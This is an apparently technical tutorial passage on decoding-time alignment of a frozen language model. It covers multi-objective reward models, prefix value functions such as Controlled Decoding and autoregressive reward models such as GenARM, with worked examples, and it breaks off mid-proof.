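# Steering a frozen language model with several token-level reward and value models

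## The task: one fixed model, several objectives, adjustable weights

Guided decoding methods change what a language model writes without retraining it. As the frozen model produces text, one or more smaller models score the possible next words, and a program adds those scores to the frozen model's own before picking a word. Researchers also call this test-time or decoding-time alignment, where "alignment" means fitting the output to what people want, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humor.

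With a separate scorer for each objective, a user can decide how much each one counts and change this from one request to the next. The user does this by setting the preference weights, $w_1$ to $w_k$, which are usually non-negative and sum to 1. (Engineers also use "weights" for a model's trained parameters, which stay fixed here.) The older approach is to train the language model itself on one fixed blend of objectives. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that this scales badly because even a few objectives can be weighted in unlimited ways, and each weighting needs its own training run. The language model may also be too large to train. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) lacked the hardware to train a 65-billion-parameter model, so they steered it with 7-billion-parameter scorers. More recently, *UniARM*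 (2026) replaces the separate scorers with a single one that takes the preference weights as an input.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), the string *abcababc* becomes *dcddc* when *d* replaces *ab*, and then *ede* when *e* replaces *dc*. On English text, the procedure turns roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words become single tokens.

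Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, the model's last layer outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by the total, which gives a probability for each possible next token, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A program then draws a token at random from these probabilities, or takes the likeliest one (greedy decoding), and *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes what follows: the new token joins the context and the model runs again. The loop ends when a special end-of-text token comes up. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities,

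$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The frozen model is therefore called the *base policy*. Adding a number $c$ to a token's logit multiplies its probability by $e^c$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. All guided decoding relies on this effect, and it requires access to the model's logits but not to its parameters.

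### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that assigns one number to a prompt and a finished response. Builders usually make one by giving a language model a new last layer that outputs this number. They train it on comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 112,000 such pairs for training. Other datasets label each objective separately, so builders can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

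To get from comparisons to numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred in half of judgements. The higher-reward response is preferred in 73% of judgements when the gap is 1, and in 88% when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this assumes each response has a hidden true reward, which annotators perceive with random noise that follows a particular distribution.

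The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. The reward model also never fits the annotators' preferences perfectly. The one that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained on HH-RLHF in *ARGS* agreed with the annotators on 74.58% of held-out pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what people want and concludes that optimising against it requires some way to limit the optimisation.

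### The objective and its solution

For given weights, the quantity to raise is the weighted sum of rewards, $R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$. A decoder that pursued only this sum could, as *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns, settle on unnatural text that the base policy would hardly ever write and that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges a price for leaving the base policy:

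$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero only when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price. A small $\beta$ lets the rewards pull hard, so $1/\beta$ is the *guidance strength*. (Notation varies a good deal between papers; some write $\lambda$ for the strength, and some even write $\beta$ for it.)

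The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) derives this with Lagrange multipliers. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, has a shorter proof: substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, and for any policy $\pi$ the value comes out as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and vanishes only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

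Xu and colleagues tried a prompt asking how to post tweets that look as if they came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness suggested using the president's real profile photo, one trained only for harmlessness refused, and a frozen model steered by both rewards warned of legal trouble and proposed a parody account. To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose the base policy has two possible responses to this prompt, explaining the forgery with probability 0.7 and suggesting the parody account with probability 0.3. The forgery scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and the parody scores 1 and 3. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, the weighted sums are 0 for the forgery and 2 for the parody.

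| Weights (helpful, harmless) | β | Forgery | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | – | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% |

At $\beta = 0.5$ and equal weights, for instance, the parody's probability is proportional to $0.3 \times e^{2/0.5} \approx 16.4$ and the forgery's to $0.7 \times e^0 = 0.7$. Changing the weights can reverse the outcome without any training. It can also produce a worse answer than no steering, as in the last row, where the result follows from the user's choice to give helpfulness nine times as much weight.

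### From whole responses to the next token

Real models have far more than two possible responses. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are $10^{400}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, too many to list and score to compute $Z(x)$. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step the decoder needs a score for every candidate token, but the reward models score only finished responses. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by assigning zero reward to every token except the one that ends the text.

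The whole-response solution nevertheless implies an exact rule for single tokens. Write $s$ for the prompt plus the text so far and $sa$ for the same text with token $a$ added. Under $\pi^*$, the probability that $a$ comes next is the total probability of all responses beginning with $sa$, divided by the total for all those beginning with $s$. Each total is the base policy's probability of the opening, times the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the ways the base policy might finish it, divided by $Z(x)$. In the ratio $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is

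$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid sa\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]}.$$

Now define the *soft value* of a piece of unfinished text as

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big].$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out and the rule becomes $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp(V_{\text{soft}}(sa)/\beta)$. Exact steering therefore adds $V_{\text{soft}}(sa)/\beta$ to each candidate token's logit. Zhang proves this result, as do Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Q♯*. The result requires that the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, which is true when the model only generates text. Zhang shows that the result can fail when the model calls outside tools with random outputs.

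The *average value* is simpler. It is the reward that the finished text will get on average if the base policy completes it:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[R \mid s\big].$$

Replacing the soft value with this average can change which token ranks higher. In the example of the president's tweets, with equal weights and $\beta = 0.5$, suppose the base policy opens with "You" or "No", each half the time. After "You" it writes the forgery 70% of the time (reward 0) and the parody 30% of the time (reward 2). After "No" it always writes a refusal (reward 1). The average value of "You" is 0.6, below the refusal's 1, so steering by average values lowers the probability of "You" from 50% to 31%. The soft value of "You" is 1.42, above the refusal's 1, so exact steering raises the probability to 70%.

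The exact rule does better because steering continues after the first token. Once the text has begun with "You", the steered policy will go on to suggest the parody 96% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.92. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.50 for departing from the base policy gives the soft value, 1.42. The average value is instead calculated as if the base policy will finish the text unaided. The gap between the two values depends on $\beta$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the soft value approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and the best attainable reward when $\beta$ is small. In the example, it would rise from 0.6 to 2 as $\beta$ decreases.

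Mudgal and colleagues prove that average values exactly solve a different problem, in which the decoder weighs each token as if the base policy would write everything after it. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-response one. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems, guidance by soft values gave more correct answers and a smaller KL divergence than guidance by average values. But the soft-value method also gathered training data differently and used a different loss function, so the improvement can't be attributed to soft values alone. On a path-finding puzzle, the two methods did about equally well.

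### Two early ways round the difficulty

The quickest fix is to score unfinished text with an ordinary whole-response reward model. ARGS (Khanov et al.) takes the base model's most likely next tokens, typically ten, and scores the text so far with each one appended. It multiplies each score by a strength factor and adds the result to the base model's own output for that token. On LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, this raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but the same reward model both steered and graded the text, which inflates the figure. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the steered text as good or better in 64.33% of comparisons. Increasing the strength factor helped only up to a point, after which even the average reward fell.

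*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry training on finished responses places no constraint on the scores of unfinished ones. In the extreme case, a reward model could give every incomplete text a zero and still fit the comparisons perfectly, but it would then steer only the last token. The gains from ARGS suggest that real reward models do carry some signal on partial text, though not a dependable one. When Xu and colleagues tested ARGS on the Tulu 2 models of 2023, its output often turned to gibberish as responses grew longer.

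*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the reward model only finished text. It generates a complete response for each of ten candidate tokens and scores that response. The completions come from a model that has already had alignment training, so they resemble what a steered policy would write next. This answers the main objection to average values. But a 128-token answer would require generating about 80,000 tokens of trial text. Even when Xu and colleagues cut each completion to 20 tokens, generating 128 tokens took 130.53 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 7.74 seconds for ARGS.

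Reports of Transfer-Q's quality conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference comparisons, and Transfer-Q won or tied at least 70% of the time. In the test by Xu and colleagues, it lost to DPO 64% of the time. Their shortened completions may account for much of that, since the reward model was again scoring unfinished text. Adjustable weights pose a more basic problem, because Transfer-Q needs an aligned model to write the completions, and no one has an aligned model for every setting of the weights. Chakraborty and colleagues have a variant that starts from a model aligned to some other reward and corrects for the difference, but generating full completions still takes too much computation for most uses.

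### What a builder has to decide

Both methods use a reward model trained for another purpose. The alternative is to train a scorer for unfinished text from the start. This can be a prefix value function, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response, or an autoregressive reward model, which is built like a language model and gives each token a reward. Combining several scorers raises two problems. Their scores need a common scale, or a harmlessness score running from −10 to 10 will dominate a humour score between 0 and 1 at almost any weights. Also, even perfect soft values, learned separately for each objective, do not add up to the soft value of the weighted sum of rewards.

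Then the builder has to test whether changing the weights has the intended effect. For example, doubling the weight on harmlessness should make answers more harmless, not just different. The builder also needs a way to set the weights, because few people could state their own precisely. Finally, or perhaps first, the builder has to decide whether to steer a single frozen model at all, or to train a model for each objective and mix the models' predictions or average their parameters.

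## Training a value function that scores partial responses

A prefix value function is a network that directly estimates $V_{\text{avg}}$, the average value of an unfinished response, so that, unlike in Transfer-Q, the decoder does not have to generate trial completions. The best-known recipe is Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., ICML 2024), where the network is called a prefix scorer.

### The per-token problem

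Since only the final token earns a reward, every earlier choice has to rest on a forecast. Suppose that after the text $s$ the decoder draws the next token from some distribution $\pi$. Controlled Decoding defines the *advantage* of $\pi$ as the amount by which this single choice raises the expected final reward, if the base policy then writes everything after it:

$$A(s;\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V_{\text{avg}}(sa) \;-\; V_{\text{avg}}(s).$$

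The base policy has an advantage of zero, because $V_{\text{avg}}(s)$ is itself the average of $V_{\text{avg}}(sa)$ over the base policy's next tokens. To do better, the decoder must depart from the base policy, and the objective charges for that departure at every token:

$$J(s;\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,A(s;\pi) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Theorem 2.1 of the paper gives the one distribution that maximises this:

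$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(V_{\text{avg}}(sa)/\beta\big).$$

Substituting $q$ into the objective gives $\log Z(s) - V_{\text{avg}}(s)/\beta - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = q$, so this choice maximizes the objective. In practice, the decoder adds the scorer's output, divided by $\beta$, to each candidate token's logit.

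This is the problem that Mudgal and colleagues call more restrictive than the whole-response one, and in the tweets example its solution favoured the worse opening. Zhou and colleagues prove that stronger guidance does not always fix this. In their example, a rare good ending follows an opening with a poor average reward. As the guidance strength grows, the reward approaches 0.1 when steering by average values and 1 when steering exactly. The proof also shows that *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), which arrived at the same formula independently, is wrong to present it as the solution to the whole-response problem.

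### CD-FUDGE and CD-Q

Nobody has the true average values to train on, since each one would take many completions of the same prefix. Mudgal and colleagues offer two substitutes. CD-FUDGE samples a complete response $y$ from the base policy, scores it with the reward model, and trains the scorer $V_\theta$ to predict that final reward from every prefix:

$$\ell_{\text{FUDGE}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

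Any single label may be far off, but the prediction that minimises squared error for a prefix is the mean of its labels, which approaches the prefix's average value over many samples. Mudgal and colleagues prove that each training step points in the right direction on average. Their proof that training converges also assumes a condition that rules out bad local minima, and large neural networks may not satisfy that condition.

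The name comes from an older method, *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which trained a network to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. Its decoder multiplies each token's probability by the predicted probability of the attribute. If the predictions are right, then by Bayes' rule this samples exactly from the base policy's distribution over texts that have the attribute. Controlled Decoding keeps the labelling scheme but replaces the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward and puts the average reward in an exponent, so its sampling is no longer exact in this sense.

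CD-Q instead uses the Bellman identity, which relates the value of a text to the values one token later:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,V_{\text{avg}}(sa).$$

The scorer's own current estimates stand in for the unknown values on the right. The loss is

$$\ell_{Q} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - v_t\big)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is $r(x,y)$ if the text has ended, and otherwise $\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, a)$. Each update treats $v_t$ as a fixed number, even though it depends on the parameters in training.

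The example of the president's tweets shows the difference. Suppose each suggestion is a single token. After "You", the base policy generates the forgery 70% of the time (reward 0) and the parody 30% of the time (reward 2), so the true value of "You" is 0.6. Suppose the training response is "You", then the parody, then the end-of-text token, and the half-trained scorer gives 0.4 to "You" plus the forgery, 1.5 to "You" plus the parody, and 1.8 to the finished parody response.

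| Text so far | True value | CD-FUDGE target | CD-Q target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.6 | 2 | 0.73 |
| "You" + parody | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| "You" + parody + end | 2 | 2 | 2 |

CD-FUDGE's target for "You" is much too high here. It would be 0 in 70% of samples, and the average over all samples is 0.6. CD-Q's target is $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.73$, which is closer to that average because it accounts for a forgery that this response does not contain. The remaining error comes from the scorer's own mistakes. Training corrects these from the end backwards, starting with the finished response, then the text one token shorter, then "You".

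CD-Q can also learn from responses that the base policy did not write. If 80% of the training responses beginning with "You" continued with the parody, CD-FUDGE would learn a value of 1.6. CD-Q would still use the base policy's own probabilities of 30% and 70%, and learn a value of 0.6. This requires the base policy's next-token probabilities at every position in the training data.

In Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), Han and colleagues train the scorer with TD(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning method whose target blends the final reward with the scorer's own estimates at later points in the same response. Here λ controls the blend, not the guidance strength. At λ = 1 the target is the final reward alone, which makes the method the same as CD-FUDGE. On the HH helpfulness and harmlessness data, with Llama-2 7B (a 2023 model), the blend achieved higher reward than λ = 1 at the same KL divergence.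 GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to those of a DPO-trained model in 55% of comparisons.

### One score per candidate, or all at once

The Controlled Decoding scorer outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary in a single pass. Han and colleagues found such a network hard to train, because it has tens of thousands of outputs and most tokens rarely occur in a given context. Their own scorer gives one number per text, so it has to run once for each candidate token. To reduce computation, they score only the base model's most likely tokens (20 in one experiment) and assign the average of those scores to all other tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs on school arithmetic problems, and scoring candidates one by one was slightly more accurate (82.3% against 81.4%).

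Scoring many candidates is practical if the scorer is small. Han and colleagues steered Llama-2 7B with a 1-billion-parameter scorer, and GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to the unsteered model's in 68% of comparisons, although a larger scorer did better. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to raise Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%.

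Scoring only a few candidates also makes it possible to steer models that are available only through a company's API. OpenAI's API for GPT-3.5 returned scores for the five most likely next tokens. Han and colleagues added their value function's scores to these and raised the model's success rate at using a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%.

### How good the scorers were

Mudgal and colleagues tested how well their scorers rate finished responses, using 1,500 human comparisons from HH. All the models in this test come from Google's PaLM 2 family, released in 2023.

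| Agreement with people | Full reward model | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| On test data | 70.9% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| On training data | 80.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the scorers' margin above chance on test data was over a third smaller than the reward model's. Complete responses are also the easiest case for the scorers, because there are no continuations left to average over and a perfect scorer would give the same score as the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Training the scorers on Reddit conversations rather than HH dialogues probably also reduced their accuracy. The 0.2 percentage point gap between CD-FUDGE and CD-Q on test data is far too small to be meaningful with 1,500 comparisons.

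When the reward was response length, however, CD-FUDGE's predictions scattered much more widely around the true length than CD-Q's, as the worked example suggests. Both scorers still steered length well token by token, and got a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering added little, and the large gains came from sampling several blocks of text and keeping the one with the best score.

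Mudgal and colleagues then used the CD-Q scorer, which they had trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model, to steer two larger ones. It did about as well as best-of-K, which generates K full responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The scorer predicts how the small model would finish a text, and a larger model would finish it differently, so in theory the scores should be less accurate for the larger models. Evidently the scores still identify promising openings well enough.

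### Why token-by-token steering is sometimes weak

The contrast between steering tokens and choosing blocks turned up again in Integrated Value Guidance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compared two kinds of score. One came from a scorer trained with the CD-FUDGE loss. The other was the difference between the log-probabilities that two small language models gave to a token, where one of the two had been through DPO training and the other had not. They call this difference an implicit value function. When they steered Meta's Llama-2 chat models of 2023, a separate reward model, UltraRM, gave the answers these average scores:

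| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.24 | 1.94 |
| Trained scorer, every token | 1.26 | 1.87 |
| Log-probability difference, every token | 1.53 | 2.16 |
| Trained scorer, choosing 30-token chunks | 2.58 | 2.79 |
| Difference for tokens, scorer for chunks | 2.95 | 3.08 |

The trained scorer barely helped when it guided single tokens, but it was better than the other score at guiding chunks. Integrated Value Guidance therefore uses the trained scorer to choose chunks and the other score to guide single tokens. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.51% to 26.51%. However, both small models must run at every token and share the base model's vocabulary. Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing chunks with the trained scorer alone may be more efficient.

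Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, offer an explanation for the weak token scores. They found that a scorer trained to predict the same final reward from every prefix tends to give nearly the same value at every position, especially after the first few tokens. Steering depends entirely on the differences between candidates, so flat scores barely steer. Their remedy is to require only that the *average* of the scores over a response match the reward:

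$$\ell_{\text{AVL}} = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\Big)^2,$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average score on harmful requests was −6.47 without steering, 12.99 with the ordinary loss and 16.25 with the new one. On general instructions the scores were 1.81, 3.13 and 5.53. The grader was a different model from the one that supplied the training rewards, although both belong to the same Skywork family.

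A theoretical weakness of the new loss is that an individual score need not equal the average reward of responses that begin with its prefix. For example, scores of 0 and 4 fit a reward of 2 as well as scores of 2 and 2 do. Hu and colleagues criticise the ordinary loss for giving every prefix of a response the same label, but with enough samples from the base policy, those labels average to the correct value for each prefix. That guarantee does not apply to their experiments, which used existing datasets of responses to avoid generating new ones. Their results are good evidence that the ordinary loss goes wrong on such data, but weaker evidence that it does so on fresh samples from the base policy.

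Value functions don't always give flat scores. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, token-by-token steering with average values raised Llama 3 8B's score from 69.1% to 77.8% on school arithmetic, where every answer is either right or wrong. It did not help on competition problems (25.4% before, 24.9% after). A precise reward probably makes it easier to learn which tokens matter, but Han and colleagues also succeeded on HH with noisier preference rewards.

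### Training on steered text

A scorer trained only on the base policy's text has another weakness. Its steering leads the model into text that the base policy would seldom produce, where the scorer has had the least training. To address this, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) samples four responses to each prompt instead of one, trains a scorer on them, and uses that scorer to steer the generation of training data for a second round. On HH dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the result to the unsteered model in 77.52% of comparisons, and a third round added little. The figure was 68.49% for VAS and 64.85% for FUDGE, but each used an eighth as much training computation.

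This changes what the scorer predicts. Its second-round labels come from responses that the steered model finished, so they reflect steering later in the text, which $V_{\text{avg}}$ does not. But they are no longer averages over the base policy, so Theorem 2.1 no longer describes the outcome. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by letting the steered model write the opening, switching to the base policy at a random point, and recording the reward of the finished text. The scorer is then trained on openings that steering produces, while its labels still describe the base policy. A second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on arithmetic and from 67.4% to 68.5% on competition problems.

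Their scorer also predicts the probability of each possible reward instead of only the average, so a program can compute the soft value for any $\beta$ without retraining the scorer. In the tweets example, the soft value of 1.42 for "You" can be computed from the 70% chance of a reward of 0 and the 30% chance of a reward of 2, but not from the average of 0.6 alone.

### What to check before using a scorer

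Controlled Decoding can also fail outright. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got modest gains from it on Qwen3-8B, where the average reward on HH rose from 2.76 to 3.09. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, they trained the value function on ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward fell as soon as they increased the guidance strength. With a different reward model, the best gain was 0.06, which they consider indistinguishable from noise. Neither doubling the data nor changing the network's design helped. ARGS, which needs no trained scorer, raised the reward on the same Llama model from −0.24 to 1.87.

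Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with trained scorers easily beating ARGS. But Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on the base model's last hidden layer, while Hu and colleagues adapted a whole language model as large as the base. Wang and colleagues suspect that their scorer could not generalise because Llama responded too differently to the training and test prompts. They did not test this, but a builder can by drawing evaluation prompts from the intended use.

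Checking the scorer on finished responses takes the least compute. Mudgal and colleagues ran this check and describe it as necessary but not sufficient. To test unfinished responses, Han and colleagues cut responses short, had the model complete each prefix ten times, and compared the average reward with the scorer's prediction. As they enlarged the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the reward of the steered text rose from 0.287 to 0.411. An average over ten completions is still noisy, so even a perfect scorer would show a mean squared error of about 0.08 for "You" in the tweets example.

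A scorer can have a low error on this test and still give nearly the same score to every candidate token, since it may do well just by recognising which prompts tend to earn high rewards. A builder should therefore also complete the text from several candidate tokens after the same prefix, and check whether the scorer ranks the candidates in the same order as their completions' rewards. Some of the prefixes should come from steered text. The builder should then try guidance at low strengths, with a second reward model or human readers as judges. If the reward does not rise even there, stronger guidance is unlikely to help.

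The same tests should be repeated for each new base model. The scorer from *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, trained on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, also improved Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but like the PaLM 2 result, this shows transfer only within one model family. With several objectives, each scorer needs its own tests. If the harmlessness scorer gives nearly the same score to every candidate continuation, the user's weight on harmlessness will have little effect at any setting.

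## Training an autoregressive reward model for each objective

An autoregressive reward model (ARM) learns scores for single tokens directly from people's comparisons of finished responses, so unlike a prefix value function, it needs no other reward model to label its training data. Xu and colleagues introduced ARMs in *GenARM* (ICLR 2025). *UniARM* and the earlier *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) each use a single ARM as their scorer.

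### A reward for every token

An ARM has the architecture of an ordinary language model. Given a prompt and the text so far, it outputs a probability $\pi_r$ for every token in the vocabulary. Its reward for a response is the log of the probability it gives to that response, which is a sum over the tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

These rewards are never positive, but only the differences between them matter. The reward for a candidate next token $a$ is $\log \pi_r(a \mid s)$, so one forward pass scores the whole vocabulary, whereas ARGS needs one for each candidate. At each step, GenARM runs the base policy once and the ARM once, and samples from

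$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\;\pi_r(a \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

In other words, it adds $\log \pi_r(a \mid s)/\beta$ to each token's logit.

### The loss on a pair of short responses

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss with the summed log-probabilities as rewards:

$$\ell_{\text{ARM}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big).$$

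The constant $\beta_r$ applies only during training and is separate from the $\beta$ that sets the guidance strength. To see how the loss works, take the prompt about the president's tweets and suppose an annotator judging harmlessness prefers "Post parodies instead" to "Post convincing forgeries". With each word as one token, a half-trained ARM might give these probabilities (the figures are invented):

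| | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Post: 0.5 | parodies: 0.1 | instead: 0.4 | −3.91 |
| Rejected | Post: 0.5 | convincing: 0.2 | forgeries: 0.5 | −3.00 |

The preferred response's reward is 0.92 lower than the other response's. With $\beta_r = 0.5$, the ARM assigns probability $\sigma(-0.46) = 0.39$ to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.95. If training raises the probability of "parodies" to 0.4 and lowers that of "convincing" to 0.05, the preferred response's reward becomes 1.86 higher than the other's, and the loss falls to 0.33.

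The loss depends only on the two totals, so its gradient pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, all equally. The two pushes on "Post" cancel because it has the same context in both responses. Over many pairs, the pushes on words that are equally common in good and bad responses should roughly cancel too, while a word like "forgeries" is mostly pushed down. An ARM can therefore learn which tokens matter from labels on whole responses. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an ARM trained for harmlessness, which gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in another.

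Two answers can only illustrate this, not test it, and the cancelling may be incomplete. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMdoctor* that an ARM can reach the right total by putting high rewards on neutral words such as "and" or "the", which dilutes the signal from the words people care about.

$\beta_r$ sets the scale of the scores. If annotators prefer one response to another three times out of four, the loss is lowest when $\beta_r$ times the gap in log-probability equals $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The gap is then 2.2 at $\beta_r = 0.5$ and 110 at $\beta_r = 0.01$. A short training run may stop well before reaching the larger gap, but ARMs trained with different values of $\beta_r$ should not be expected to share a scale.

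### What DPO has and an ARM lacks

The DPO loss, where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, looks almost the same:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta_{\text{DPO}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta_{\text{DPO}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model before training. DPO therefore rewards a *change* in probability, while an ARM's reward is the probability itself. If the figures in the table came from an untrained model, DPO would start with a gap of zero and a loss of 0.69 on this pair, as on every other pair. The ARM would start with a loss of 0.95 because its untrained model happens to favour the forgeries, and training would first have to undo that.

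Xu and colleagues drop the reference model so that an ARM can later steer any model with the same vocabulary, including a much larger one, whereas DPO ties training to one base model. Dropping the reference model is not strictly necessary for this flexibility, since Integrated Value Guidance keeps one and still steers larger models. The ARM's practical advantage over that method is that only one small model has to run at each step instead of two.

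Because the ARM's reward has no reference model subtracted from it, an ARM changes the output even before training, when the DPO difference would still be zero for every token. If the untrained ARM is a copy of the base policy and $\beta = 1$, the formula squares the base policy's probabilities and rescales them, so "convincing" goes from twice as likely as "parodies" to four times as likely. This makes the text more predictable, which a judge may reward even though the ARM has learned nothing about preferences. A builder can measure this effect by steering with the untrained ARM, then subtract any improvement from the trained ARM's result.

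### Every reward has an equivalent of this form

Requiring rewards to be log-probabilities does not limit which human choices they can predict or which optimal policies they can have, even though the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy. Theorem 3 of GenARM shows that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\log \pi_r(y \mid x)$.

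The proof constructs it. Take any reward $r$ and define

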